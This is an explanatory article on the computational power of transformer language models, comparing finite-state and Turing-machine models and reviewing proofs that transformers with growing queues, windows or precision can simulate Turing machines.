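# Whether transformer language models are Turing-complete with tools, and whether they search over programs

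## Turing machines, finite-state machines and how a language model generates text

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind large language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Given some text, it returns a probability for every possible next piece. Computability theory, the branch of mathematics concerned with which problems a mechanical procedure can solve at all, can be used to study the limits of what such a network could compute. A system is Turing-complete if it can compute anything that any computer can, given enough memory and time. In *Position*, Cui, Wei and He (2026) list more than a dozen papers from a line of work claiming that transformers are Turing-complete, and argue that most of them prove something else.

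A transformer with a fixed window of text and fixed-size numbers is a finite device. Connected to a memory that can grow without limit, the same network can in principle be part of a system that can carry out any computation. A separate, more speculative claim is that language models, when they learn or predict, are in effect searching through programs for the ones that explain their data. Both claims rest on a few definitions, the oldest of which dates from 1936.

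### Turing machines

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) modelled a person calculating on paper as a machine. The machine has a finite number of states, because the person's memory is limited, and an unlimited tape in place of the paper. The tape is a row of squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite set, and a head scans one square at a time. A finite table, called the transition rule, specifies all of the machine's behaviour. For each pair of current state and scanned symbol, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head by one square, and the next state.

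The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a very small example, a machine with two states, q1 and q2, that writes 010101… forever. A blank square counts as 0.

| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 0 | 0 | right | q2 |
| q2 | 0 | 1 | right | q1 |

The machine starts in q1 on an empty tape. In step 1 it reads 0, writes 0, moves right and enters q2. In step 2 it reads 0, writes 1, moves right and returns to q1. In step 3 it reads 0, writes 0, moves right and enters q2 again, and the tape now holds 010. (A complete table also needs rows for reading a 1, but this machine never meets one, because it always moves on to fresh tape.)

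The definition assumes that the tape never runs out and that a computation may take any finite number of steps. These idealisations ensure that a function doesn't count as uncomputable merely because a machine lacks the space or time to compute it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some functions that are computable in theory may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe.

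Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that if a mechanical procedure can solve a problem, some Turing machine can solve it too. Under this thesis, the Turing machine is both a standard for comparing computing systems and a limit on what they can compute. Some problems are beyond that limit. Turing proved, for instance, that no Turing machine can determine, for every Turing machine, whether that machine will ever print a given symbol.

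So far each task has needed its own machine. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine, given a description of it on the tape. Turing wrote the other machine's rules as text, with state number i as the letter D followed by i copies of A, and symbol number j as D followed by j copies of C. The second row of the table above becomes DAADDCRDA. One part of the universal machine's tape holds these rules, and another holds a running record of the simulated machine's tape, head position and state. In each round, the universal machine compares the current state and symbol with each rule in turn until it finds a match, then copies out the record with the change that rule calls for.

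The universal machine's table never changes, and it runs a different computation when given a different program on its tape. A language model with frozen weights (the numbers that training sets) could conceivably run arbitrary programs in the same way, with each program supplied as text.

### What a machine without a tape can and cannot do

A Turing machine without its tape is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It reads its input once from left to right, updates its state at each symbol, and gives an answer determined by its final state. *Functions with Infinite domains, Automata, and Regular expressions* (Barak, 2023) describes it as an algorithm that makes a single pass over the input with constant memory. An algorithm with c bits of memory can be in at most 2^c states, so limiting a machine to finite memory is equivalent to limiting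 it to finitely many states.

A finite-state machine can easily determine parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. It needs only two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", switches at every 1 and stays put at every 0. On the input 1011 it passes through odd, odd, even and odd, so it answers yes. The same two states are enough for a string of any length. Tracking several parities at once multiplies the number of states, but only by a fixed factor. For example, *Computability and Complexity* (Chen, 2023) gives a four-state machine that tracks whether the number of a's and the number of b's are both even.

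No finite-state machine can tell, for strings of every length, whether two bit strings with a separator between them, such as 0110#0110, are equal. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits, so at least two different strings, u and v, must leave a machine with 1,000 states in the same state when it reaches the separator. From then on it can't distinguish them, so it gives the same answer to u#u, where the strings are equal, and to v#u, where they are not. One of those answers is wrong. The same argument applies to any finite number of states, and a machine with a million states fails by length 20. Cui and colleagues put two more tasks in the same class, recognising a string followed by its mirror image and checking whether a sum of two binary numbers is correct.

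A Turing machine can solve the equality task for strings of any length with the same small table. It crosses off the first bit on the left, keeps that bit's value in its state, and moves right past the separator to the first uncrossed bit. It compares the two bits, crosses off the second, and returns for the next bit on the left. It rejects at the first mismatch, or if one side runs out before the other. The state never has to hold more than one bit of the strings, because the tape stores them and the crossed-off bits show how far the machine has got. The method is slow, taking about two trillion head moves to compare two strings of a million bits each.

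### Turing-completeness and inputs of any length

A class of systems is Turing-complete if, for every function that some Turing machine computes, the class contains a system that computes it too. Cui and colleagues point out that this definition requires each single system to accept inputs of unbounded length. Without that requirement, a finite-state machine could do as well as a Turing machine, because a maximum input length makes every task finite, and a table of answers can solve any finite task. For example, a finite-state machine with enough states can solve the equality task for all strings of up to ten bits.

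One system must also serve for all input lengths. A Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates with a fixed number of input wires, handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study families of circuits with one member per length. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of questions whose answer depends only on the length of the input. For each length the right answer is a constant, and a trivial circuit outputs it. Each such question therefore has a family of tiny circuits that solves it, even if no Turing machine can decide the question. But nobody has a procedure for finding the right circuit for each length in the undecidable cases. Showing that some device works for each length therefore doesn't establish Turing-completeness, which requires a single device that works for every length.

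Every real computer has finite memory and is therefore, strictly speaking, a finite-state machine. A programming language such as Python is Turing-complete only if we ignore the memory limit. The label is still useful, because a correct Python program for comparing strings would handle longer strings if given more storage, whereas a lookup table for ten-bit strings would have to be replaced. Similarly, we can ask whether a language model, unchanged, would keep giving right answers if its surroundings supplied more memory.

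### How a transformer produces text

A piece of software called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Cui and colleagues then treat a trained transformer as a function

T : Σ^N → Δ(Σ)

where Σ is the vocabulary, N is the context window (the largest number of tokens that the model can read in one step) and Δ(Σ) is the set of probability distributions over the vocabulary. In words: N tokens go in, and a probability for each possible next token comes out. If the text is shorter than N, filler tokens make up the difference.

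Two constants, N and the precision, matter more for computability than the network's inner workings. The precision is the number of bits that store each number inside the model, and it is fixed in deployed models. Some theoretical work instead assumes exact fractions or real numbers. This assumption matters because the digits of a single exact fraction can encode the contents of a whole tape.

With both constants fixed, T is in principle a finite table, though a very large one. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, the number of possible inputs has about five million digits. T keeps nothing from one use to the next, so any memory the system has must be in the text or somewhere outside the model.

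A decoding rule picks each token from the model's probability distribution. Chat systems often draw the token at random according to the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and theorists usually prefer it because it makes the model deterministic, like the Turing machines they compare it to. Random drawing with a fixed seed is also deterministic. The lecture notes *Transformers with intermediate steps* (2024) point out that greedy decoding does not always find the most probable text. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, and the most probable continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a text of probability 0.30, although the text that starts with B has probability 0.36.

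The chosen token is then added to the end of the text, and the model takes the longer text as input and returns a distribution for the next token. This loop, called autoregressive decoding, starts from a prompt, the text that the user or developer supplies, and runs until the model produces a token that signals the end. Once the text is longer than the context window, additional software, called the context manager, must select which tokens the model receives at each step.

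Each use of T performs a bounded amount of work, and some problems need more. Because its output is fed back, the model can write intermediate results before its answer, then read them and build on them. These intermediate tokens are called the chain of thought. Asked for 101 × 101, a model might produce 10201 at once, or it might first write that 101 × 100 is 10100 and that 10100 + 101 is 10201. Parity is a simpler example. Given 1011, the model writes "odd, odd, even, odd", one word per bit. It needs only the previous word and the next bit to produce each word, so the written word serves the same purpose as the state in the two-state machine. Strobl and colleagues conclude that intermediate steps vastly increase what a transformer can compute in theory, and note that practitioners have seen the benefit too.

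In a tool call, the model writes a request in an agreed format, for example to do a calculation, search the web, read a file or run Python code. Ordinary software recognises the request, carries it out and inserts the result into the text as new tokens, and decoding continues from there. The model itself still only maps tokens to a distribution over the next token. Storage that the model can read and write through tool calls is called external memory, and it need not be limited by the size of the context window.

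Cui and colleagues point out that if a tool can execute arbitrary Python programs, the whole system is Turing-complete whatever the transformer does. An unqualified claim that "language models with tools are Turing-complete" is therefore ambiguous, because it may describe Python rather than the transformer.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

The capacity of a system of this kind is what it could compute if someone were free to choose its weights, prompts and tools for the purpose. Proofs can settle questions about capacity once the assumptions are explicit.

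The capacity to represent a computation is necessary but does not determine what a trained model computes. Parity is again an example. Strobl and colleagues report that Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer that recognises parity, while Bhattamishra and colleagues found in experiments that transformers failed to learn it even for strings of 2 to 50 bits. So suitable weights can exist without training producing them. A model that has learned a correct procedure may also make mistakes when carrying it out over thousands of steps. Only experiments can show how often either failure happens, and their results become outdated faster than theorems do.

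The answers to the other two questions don't settle whether learning or prediction is a search over programs. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory without searching for one, and a learner might search through a class of programs too narrow to include most computations. The usual standard of comparison is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that predicts with a weighted mixture of all programs, giving more weight to shorter ones.

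A language model could resemble that ideal in several ways. Training might amount to such a search, since it adjusts the weights until the network predicts its data well. A trained model might also search within a single prompt, by weighing different rules that could have produced the text so far. An agent (a model that acts through tools in a loop) might search explicitly, by writing programs, running them and keeping those that work. These mechanisms have little in common, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

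## What one fixed transformer can compute under different ways of handling its context

The simplest context manager gives the model the latest N tokens and discards everything older. Under that rule, a fixed model is a finite-state machine, whatever its weights and however long it runs, because a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many sequences of at most N tokens.

### Counting the windows

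Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the window has a million positions. Each position holds one of 10^5 tokens (counting the filler token that pads short texts), so the number of possible windows is

(10^5)^1,000,000 = 10^5,000,000.

Each possible window can be treated as a state. When the system reads an input token, that token enters the window and the oldest one drops out, so the old window and the input token determine the new window. When the model generates a token, greedy decoding picks the most probable one given the window, so the old window alone determines the new one. Nothing else carries over between steps. The system therefore has finitely many states and makes a single pass over its input, so it is a finite-state machine.

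This argument doesn't depend on numerical precision. Even if the model calculated with exact real numbers, greedy decoding would keep only the top token, and each window would still have one successor. Sampling tokens with a fixed seed adds the states of the random number generator, but there are finitely many of those too.

A long chain of thought doesn't remove the limit. Once the input has ended, the system either stops within 10^5,000,000 steps or returns to the exact contents of an earlier window and loops forever.

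That number makes the limit look remote, but it corresponds to about two megabytes of memory. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 16.6 bits, so a million tokens hold about 16.6 million bits. A machine with that much memory can do a great deal, but it can't do a task that requires remembering three megabytes.

### A model, a decoding rule and a context manager

The count depended on what happened to the tokens that no longer fitted. Cui and colleagues make that choice part of the system's definition. Their fixed system is a triple (T, D, C), where T is the transformer with its window, weights and precision all fixed, D is a deterministic decoding rule such as greedy decoding, and C is the context manager. C maintains a string r, which starts out as the input and may have any length. At step t, the system does three things:

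w(t) = C_w(r(t))

x(t+1) = D(T(w(t)))

r(t+1) = C_r(x(t+1), r(t))

The context manager selects a window w from the string, the model and decoding rule turn that window into one new token x, and the context manager uses x to update the string. This loop runs until it meets a stopping condition. For a yes-or-no question, the system ends by producing a designated "accept" or "reject" token.

T and D together amount to a finite table, so C must maintain any memory that grows with the input. What the system can compute then depends on what C may do. If C may run Python programs, the question is trivial, so Cui and colleagues restrict C to simple bookkeeping. Besides the window and the stored string, C gets a constant amount of memory. It may take a constant number of tokens from the front of the string, add tokens to the back, or shift the window by a constant amount, but it may not run an algorithm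 of its own.

The same triple must also handle inputs of every length. Most published proofs that transformers are Turing-complete use a scaling family, in which the context window or the precision grows with the input, so they don't show whether a single fixed system is Turing-complete.

### Summarizing old context

When a conversation nears the limit, many systems replace the older part with a summary written by the model. Cui and colleagues cite the "compact" and "compress" commands of coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In their formal version, once the string has at least N − 1 tokens, the manager puts a special "summarize" token in front of the first N − 1 tokens, gives the result to the model, and replaces those N − 1 tokens with the model's output. In the simplest case, the summary is one token long.

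This can work well for parity. Suppose the window has six positions and the input is 101101001. The manager sends the model the "summarize" token and the first five bits, 10110, which contain three 1s. A suitable model returns "odd". The string is now "odd" followed by 1001, which is five tokens, so the manager requests another summary. The remaining bits contain two 1s, which leaves the parity unchanged, so the model returns "odd" again. Only that token is left, and the model can now give the answer. The same procedure works for a string of any length, because the model only needs one word to record whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

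Other tasks can't be compressed like this. Cui and colleagues prove that a Turing machine with a constant amount of working space can simulate any fixed system with a summarizing manager. The machine copies input tokens onto its work tape until it has N − 1 of them, computes the model's summary in a scratch area, erases everything except the summary, and moves on to the next tokens. It never goes back over the input, and it never stores more than N tokens plus the scratch work for one use of the model, which is a constant amount because N is constant.

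A machine with constant space has finitely many states, so a system of this kind can recognise only regular languages, the sets of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise. It therefore can't solve the equality task for arbitrarily long strings. With the million-token window above, it must fail by the time the strings are 17 million bits long, because there are then more possible strings than possible window contents. Better summaries can't help, because the second string might differ from the first at any bit, so a summary can't omit any of them. Longer chains of thought don't help either. The result still holds if a summary can fill up to half the window.

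The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that a summarizing system can recognise every regular language. The limit also rises quickly with the window size N, because doubling N squares the number of possible windows. Cui and colleagues suggest that this growth may offer another view of scaling laws, the regular improvement of language models with size, but they don't develop the idea. The theorem covers summarization alone, so it doesn't apply to a coding tool that can also reopen the original files.

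### Appending output to a queue

A different manager stores all of the text as one string and gives the model the first N tokens as input. At each step, the manager adds the model's output to the back of the string and deletes one token from the front. The string thus acts as a queue, and every token in it eventually reaches the model's window.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) introduced this way of running a language model in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. They concede that it might seem peculiar, because a model is trained to predict the token right after its window, whereas here the output goes to the end of a possibly much longer text. But it makes the model equivalent to a Lag system, a device Hao Wang described in 1963. A Lag system has a finite list of rules, and each rule gives the symbols to append when certain symbols are at the front of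 the queue.

Take a queue of four symbols, a b (c) d, where the brackets mark the position of a Turing machine's head. The aim is to move the head one place to the left. Each step looks at the first two symbols, appends a new version of the first one at the back, and deletes the old version. Three rules are enough:

- If neither symbol has brackets, append the first one unchanged.
- If only the second has brackets, append the first one with brackets.
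- If only the first has brackets, append it without them.

| Step | First two symbols | Appended | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | a b (c) d |
| 1 | a b | a | b (c) d a |
| 2 | b (c) | (b) | (c) d a (b) |
| 3 | (c) d | c | d a (b) c |
| 4 | d a | d | a (b) c d |

After four steps the queue is back in its original order, with the head on b instead of c. The same rules would work on a queue of four million symbols, even though each rule reads at most two symbols.

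Moving the head to the right is much harder. When the system rewrites a symbol, it can read the right-hand neighbour, but the left-hand neighbour has already gone to the back of the queue. Information can therefore travel only leftwards, so Schuurmans and colleagues send a marker leftwards all the way round the queue to the right-hand neighbour. Other markers record where the head started and show when the travelling marker has arrived. One marker advances a single place each time another completes a circuit, which they compare to the hands of a clock. In their full construction, each symbol is a triple of a tape symbol, the Turing machine's state if the head is there, and one of these markers.

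For a queue of n symbols, simulating one leftward move of the Turing machine takes 2n steps, and simulating one rightward move takes n(n − 1)² + 3n steps. With 1,000 symbols, a leftward move takes 2,000 steps and a rightward move takes about a billion.

Each step adds one token and removes one, so the queue never changes length. Cui and colleagues use this to show that a system with an appending manager is exactly as powerful as a Turing machine with linear space (memory of at most a fixed multiple of the input length). One direction is easy. The Turing machine can simulate the system because it can store the queue on its tape and needs only constant extra space to compute the model's next token.

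The other direction requires showing that a transformer can carry out the queue's rules. The proof constructs one with a window of just two tokens. It has a single layer with two attention heads, which mix information from different positions. If the tokens differ, one head gives about 73% of its weight to the first token and 27% to the second, and the other head does the reverse. Since these proportions are known, the next part of the network can undo the mixing and recover both tokens exactly. It contains one unit for every possible pair of tokens, and only the unit for the current pair switches on. The output layer then produces the token that the rule prescribes for that pair. The network is effectively a lookup table, and constant precision is enough for it.

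A system can compute much more in linear space than in constant space. For example, the crossing-off method for comparing two strings needs no more space than the strings themselves, so a system with an appending manager can use it on strings of any length. Its window can be far smaller than the one that failed with a summarizing manager, because the system keeps the whole string and can return to it.

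### Why two tokens per step give full universality

A queue of constant length can't be universal, because some computations need more memory than any fixed multiple of their input. With K possible symbols, a queue of length n has at most K^n different contents. An ordinary computer could therefore determine whether the system would ever produce a given symbol by running it until it stopped or the queue's contents repeated. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for all Turing machines, so a system whose queue can't grow can't simulate all of them.

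Schuurmans and colleagues remove the limit with one extra kind of rule, which appends two symbols instead of one. The symbol # marks the end of the used part of the tape. When the head moves onto it, the machine needs a fresh square. Suppose the queue is a b (#). While the head stays where it is, other rules simply rotate the symbols, and after two steps the queue is (#) a b. The new rule now deletes (#) from the front and appends a blank square with the head on it, followed by a new end marker. If 0 stands for a blank, the result is

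a b (0) #.

The queue has grown from three symbols to four, and it can grow this way as often as the computation requires. Every other rule in the construction appends just one symbol. With a window of two symbols and an output of at most two, the system can simulate any Turing machine.

The model can produce the two symbols one at a time. In the version by Schuurmans and colleagues, it keeps generating until it emits a stop token, which the software discards before the window moves on. Cui and colleagues sketch an alternative that keeps the usual output of one token per use. The manager gives the model the same two symbols twice, first with a control token for the first half of the answer and then with one for the second half. It deletes a symbol from the front only after the model has produced both halves.

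The table lists the ordinary sliding window alongside the context managers that Cui and colleagues compare. The model has a fixed window and fixed precision in every row.

| Context manager | What it stores | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the latest N tokens, discards the rest | The window | Finite-state machine |
| Summarizes old text | The window and unread input | At most constant space |
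| Appends one token, deletes one | A queue as long as the input | Exactly linear space |
| Appends one or two tokens, deletes one | A queue that can grow | Turing machine |
| Lets the model read and write an external memory | A memory that can grow | Turing machine |

### Tests on real and untrained models

The two-token transformer of Cui and colleagues is a theoretical construction, with weights chosen for the purpose. Schuurmans and colleagues asked instead whether a model already on the market could simulate a universal Turing machine. They converted a universal machine with only 15 states and two tape symbols into a Lag system with 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Only 16 of the rules append two symbols.

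The model was Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001. Its system prompt, the fixed text that precedes every request, contained copies of the whole rule set, with a pair of tokens standing for each symbol. For each rule, the model received this prompt followed by the two symbols to match, with random sampling turned off. After some experimentation with the prompt, one version produced correct replies for all 2,027 rules.

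A finite test can verify computations of any length here, because the model's input at each step is only the fixed prompt and two symbols. If the model replies correctly to every pair that can occur, it gets every step of every computation right. This assumes that the same prompt always yields the same reply. The assumption matters because a large simulation uses each rule a vast number of times, and a single wrong symbol could make the result wrong.

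Schuurmans and colleagues describe the model as "unaided", in contrast to earlier work in which software had to parse the model's output and manage an external memory. That description is generous, because ordinary software still stores the queue, which may be far longer than the window, and moves the window along it. The model only looks up one of 2,027 rules written out in its prompt. Their paper also shows that a simple table that picks each symbol from the three before it would do just as well. The experiment shows that a real model can serve as the fixed part of a universal machine, but most of the universality comes from the rules and the queue.

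In a follow-up, *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) cut the list to 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. Using a prompt found by automated search, Meta's Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct carried out all of them. They then tested untrained networks with random weights. Such a network can't follow a written prompt, so they trained a codebook that translates each symbol of the Lag system into an input for the network and translates the outputs back. Random networks of several types carried out every rule if they were above a minimum size, which depended on the architecture.

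The codebook doesn't make this result trivial, because it has to give different symbols different codes and it encodes each symbol separately. The frozen network therefore has to combine two symbols into the right output. A large random network computes many arbitrary functions of its inputs, and training the codebook finds inputs for which those functions happen to match the rules.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training doesn't create the ability to compute. They think it improves "programmability", the ease of finding a prompt that produces the desired behaviour. Their experiments with random networks support the first claim. They also argue that when a language model fails at a reasoning task, the failure can't be due to an inherent computational limit, because a suitable prompt must exist. This holds only for a model that runs on a growing queue. If the same Llama model runs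 behind a summarizing manager, the theorem of Cui and colleagues implies that no prompt will enable it to compare strings of every length. Even with the queue, the suitable prompt may be an encoded Turing machine program that would take an impractical number of steps to run.

### Whether the window belongs to the model

The finite-state argument treats N as a fixed property of the model. Hessameddin Akhlaghpour, a neuroscientist and prominent critic of Turing-completeness claims, has changed his mind about that. He examined sixteen papers in a blog post, *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* (2023, revised 2024), which later prompted the work of Cui and colleagues. He concluded that five papers wrongly claimed Turing-completeness for their models, eight presented models that were Turing-complete but differed from ordinary transformers in critical ways, and three made no such claim but could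 be misread as making it. As of October 2024, he thought nobody had shown that the standard transformer was Turing-complete without add-ons or changes to its essential properties.

The first version of the post, from April 2023, went further and stated that transformers are easily proved not to be Turing-complete, because a finite-state machine can simulate any of them. Akhlaghpour later added a correction calling this false. He had assumed that each transformer has a built-in maximum length, but attention can in principle process a sequence of any length with the same weights. The model may perform badly on long sequences, but he regards that as a separate matter of training and generalization. Since the text can keep growing and the model can store information in it, the finite-state argument doesn't apply to the weights alone.

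Cui and colleagues take the opposite view in the poster for their paper and count the context window as part of the model. They agree that changing the window's length usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, but they argue that a model that works with a short window won't necessarily work reliably with a longer one, even if the same weights can be used.

These views are compatible because they describe different objects. A service that never gives its model more than a million tokens at a time is a finite-state machine unless a context manager adds memory, but a set of weights with no limit on its input is not, at least by this argument. Removing the limit also requires specifying how the model tells positions apart. If it labels each position with a fixed number of bits, say 20, there are about a million labels, so longer inputs must repeat them.

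The disagreement over precision is similar. Akhlaghpour accepts proofs that require more and more digits, as long as the number is always finite. He compares moving to higher precision with switching to a computer with more memory. Cui and colleagues consider a model with more digits a different model. The comparison with memory is reasonable for a hand-built network whose weights stay the same while the arithmetic becomes more exact. It is weaker for a trained network, which might not make good use of the extra digits.

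### The objection that every computer is finite

A laptop is also, strictly speaking, a finite-state machine. People don't count this against laptops, so there seems to be no reason to count it against language models.

The usual answer is that we ignore the memory limit when we call a system "Turing-complete". This idealisation requires only that another square of tape be available whenever the machine needs one. The store need not be infinite, because a computation that has run for a finite time has used only a finite amount of tape. The queue with the end marker grows as needed, adding one symbol only when the head reaches #.

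*Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?* (Noosphere89, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, defends applying the term to real computers in this sense. A computer qualifies if the same code would solve larger problems as someone kept extending the machine's memory, running time and reliability. Critics in the comments reply that no one can extend these without limit, because tape, energy and time run out and a large enough memory would collapse into a black hole. They argue that the standard definition requires storage that never runs out, which no physical device can provide.

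This is true of physical objects, and defenders of the term mostly concede it, but their claim is about a design. Whether a language model's design leaves room for more storage depends on the context manager. With a growing queue, adding a disk lets the same model, with the same prompt, complete computations that would otherwise have run out of room. A disk doesn't help if the system shows the model only the latest N tokens, because the disk's contents never reach the window.

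The critics have a stronger argument, which is that many real processors can't use unlimited memory even if someone supplies it, because their addresses have a fixed length. The 6502, a chip found in many early home computers, uses 16-bit addresses, so its programs can't directly use more than 64 kilobytes. A model that had to name each location in an external store would have the same problem once the names no longer fitted in its window. But a Turing machine doesn't use addresses, because its head only moves to adjacent squares. The queue doesn't use them either, because its rules refer only to the front and the back, however long it gets.

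The critics' other main reply is that a useful notion of what a machine "can" do has to account for the time and computation it needs. Cryptography depends on such a notion, because it assumes that an attacker can perform only a limited number of operations in the time available. By this standard, the queue is very slow. At a hundred uses of the model per second, the billion steps needed to move right once along a queue of 1,000 symbols would take nearly four months.

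## Proofs that let the context window or the precision grow

In most published proofs, the model's context window covers everything it has read and written, and the model works out the contents of the tape from its chain of thought instead of using a queue managed by software. The window therefore has to grow with the computation, and in most of these proofs the precision has to grow too.

### Reconstructing the tape from a log

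Pérez, Barceló and Marinković published the first proof of this kind in 2019 and a longer version, *Attention is Turing-Complete*, in 2021. Their transformer generates one output for each step of the Turing machine instead of storing the tape. Each output records the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved.

One example is a machine that replaces the a before a b with a c. On the input aab, it moves right until it reaches the b, steps back and overwrites the a.

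| Step | Square | Reads | Writes | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a | a | right |
| 2 | 2 | a | a | right |
| 3 | 3 | b | b | left |
| 4 | 2 | a | c | stops |

The log records the symbols written and the moves, but not which square the head was on. Before step 4, the model has to determine where the head is and what that square holds. It can find the position by adding up the moves. The head started on square 1 and moved right, right and left, so it is now on square 2. It was last there in step 2, when the machine wrote an a, so the square still holds an a. If the head had never visited the square, the model would have to check the input instead.

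A transformer can do both jobs with attention. An attention head gives every visible token a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the information at those tokens. If all the scores are equal, the result is a plain average. If a move to the right counts as +1 and a move to the left as −1, the three moves above average 1/3. Multiplying that average by the number of moves gives the tape head's distance from its starting square. Another attention head compares the current square with the square at each earlier step and picks out the latest match. According to *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025), Pérez and colleagues find the match with a specially designed attention score, while a later proof by Merrill and Sabharwal uses layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales the numbers inside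 a transformer.

Longer runs need more precision, because the averages for neighbouring squares differ by only 1/t after t steps. The number of bits the model needs to tell them apart grows with the logarithm of t, reaching about 20 after a million steps and 30 after a billion. Cui and colleagues list the 2019 proof under unbounded precision because it assumes exact fractions.

The proofs also assume hardmax attention, which gives all the weight to the token with the highest score, or splits it equally among tied tokens. Real transformers use softmax attention, which makes each weight proportional to e raised to the score, so every token gets some weight.

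### Polynomially many tokens

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the transformers they studied solve exactly the polynomial-time problems when allowed polynomially many chain-of-thought steps. A Turing machine runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input length, such as n³. A transformer can simulate such a machine by writing about one token per step, so it needs only polynomially many tokens. Conversely, an ordinary computer can calculate each token in polynomial time from a history of polynomial length, so it can reproduce the whole run in polynomial time.

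The equivalence also limits what these models can solve. Zhou and Lu (2026) point out in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* that a model with a polynomially long history can't solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only polynomial memory, unless PSPACE equals the class of polynomial-time problems. Most theorists doubt that it does. Planning puzzles such as Sokoban are in PSPACE, and their solutions can require a very large number of moves on a small board.

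In these proofs each Turing machine gets its own transformer. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved that a single transformer can compute every computable function, given the right prompt for each. The prompt acts like the program on a universal Turing machine's tape. Simulating t steps takes a number of tokens proportional to t log t. The weights stay fixed, but the context window and the precision still grow as the run gets longer.

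### Using the window as a queue

All of these constructions keep the whole log in the context window, so the window grows with the running time. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) showed that the window only has to grow with the memory the computation needs, and that the precision and the number of parameters can stay constant.

Their model simulates a Post machine, a device with a finite set of states and a queue. At each step, the machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue, then uses that symbol and its current state to determine its next state and the symbol it adds at the back. A sliding window works like the queue, because the oldest token drops out whenever a new one comes in. Each token is a pair of a symbol and a state. With a window of 1,000 tokens, the model computes token 1,001 from the symbol in token 1 and the state in token 1,000.

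One layer with a single attention head is enough. The head finds the oldest token in the window by distance alone. The position code gives the oldest token a score of 2, the newest a score of 1 and all others 0, so hardmax attention selects the oldest. The next part of the network then looks up the Post machine's rule for that symbol and state. If the input is shorter than the window, no token is far enough away to score 2, so attention selects the newest token and the network writes a blank. This repeats until the window is full.

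In the queue system of Schuurmans and colleagues, software stored the queue and gave the model only two symbols at a time. Here the context window is the queue, and the model can attend to all of it but uses only the two ends.

Li and Wang's main theorem is an equality. For any memory bound s(n) that is at least the input length n,

WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)].

The left side is the class of yes-or-no problems that a constant-size transformer can solve with a window proportional to s(n), and the right side is the class that a Turing machine can solve with a tape proportional to s(n). The construction above proves that the transformer is at least as powerful as the Turing machine. It is also no more powerful, because a Turing machine can store the window on its tape and calculate each token from it, as with the appending queue. If s(n) = n, the transformer has exactly linear space, the same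 power that Cui and colleagues found for a fixed model with an appending manager.

A computation can take far more steps than it uses bits of memory. A 50-bit counter, for example, runs through about 10^15 values before it repeats. A transformer that keeps its whole log would need a window of more than 10^15 tokens to simulate the full cycle, while Li and Wang's would need a window on the order of 50 tokens.

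Li and Wang note that their transformer's position code depends on the window length. It must give its score of 2 to the token at distance s(n) − 1, so a longer window needs a different code. An explicit formula supplies the new code, and all other parameters stay the same.

They also suggest that the simulated machine could be Levin's universal search, which runs many candidate programs and solves a problem as fast as the best of them, up to a constant factor. So someone could in principle choose weights that make a small transformer search over programs, though this doesn't show that trained transformers do so.

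### The number of tokens per simulated step

A single queue is slow because the machine may have to rotate all of it to make one move. The total number of tokens is proportional to t(n) · s(n), so a computation with a million squares of tape needs about a million tokens per step. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, reduced the number of tokens by using many queues of different sizes.

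The proof represents the tape by two stacks, one for each side of the head, and spreads each stack over several levels of queues. With three levels and a million squares, the queues hold roughly 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 symbols. The squares nearest the head are in the smallest queue, so most moves take about 100 steps. When the smallest queue fills up or empties, the machine exchanges symbols with the next level. This exchange takes about 10,000 steps but happens about once every 100 moves, so it adds about 100 steps per move on average. The exchange between the second and third levels takes a million steps once every 10,000 moves, which also adds an average of 100 steps per move.

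The transformer needs an attention head for each queue. If K is the number of heads per layer times the number of layers, simulating one step of a machine with k tapes takes a number of tokens proportional to

s(n)^(6k/K).

Li and Wang put K at 1,000 to 10,000 in modern language models. With two tapes and K = 6,000, the expression is at most 2 for any memory up to 2^500 squares, so in practice the slowdown is only a constant factor. Each head looks back a fixed distance, and the distances form a geometric sequence, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens. The model therefore doesn't have to compare each new token with its whole history.

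Simulating a Turing machine is slow because the machine must move along its tape one cell at a time, while an ordinary computer can go straight to any memory address. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) therefore simulates a random-access machine, which has addresses. One of its constructions uses a number of tokens proportional to t · log²(n + t) for t instructions, or t · log(n + t) if the program never multiplies. For a billion instructions the logarithm is about 30, so ignoring constants, each instruction takes about 900 tokens with multiplication and 30 without it. The precision is fixed in this construction, but the width of the network grows.

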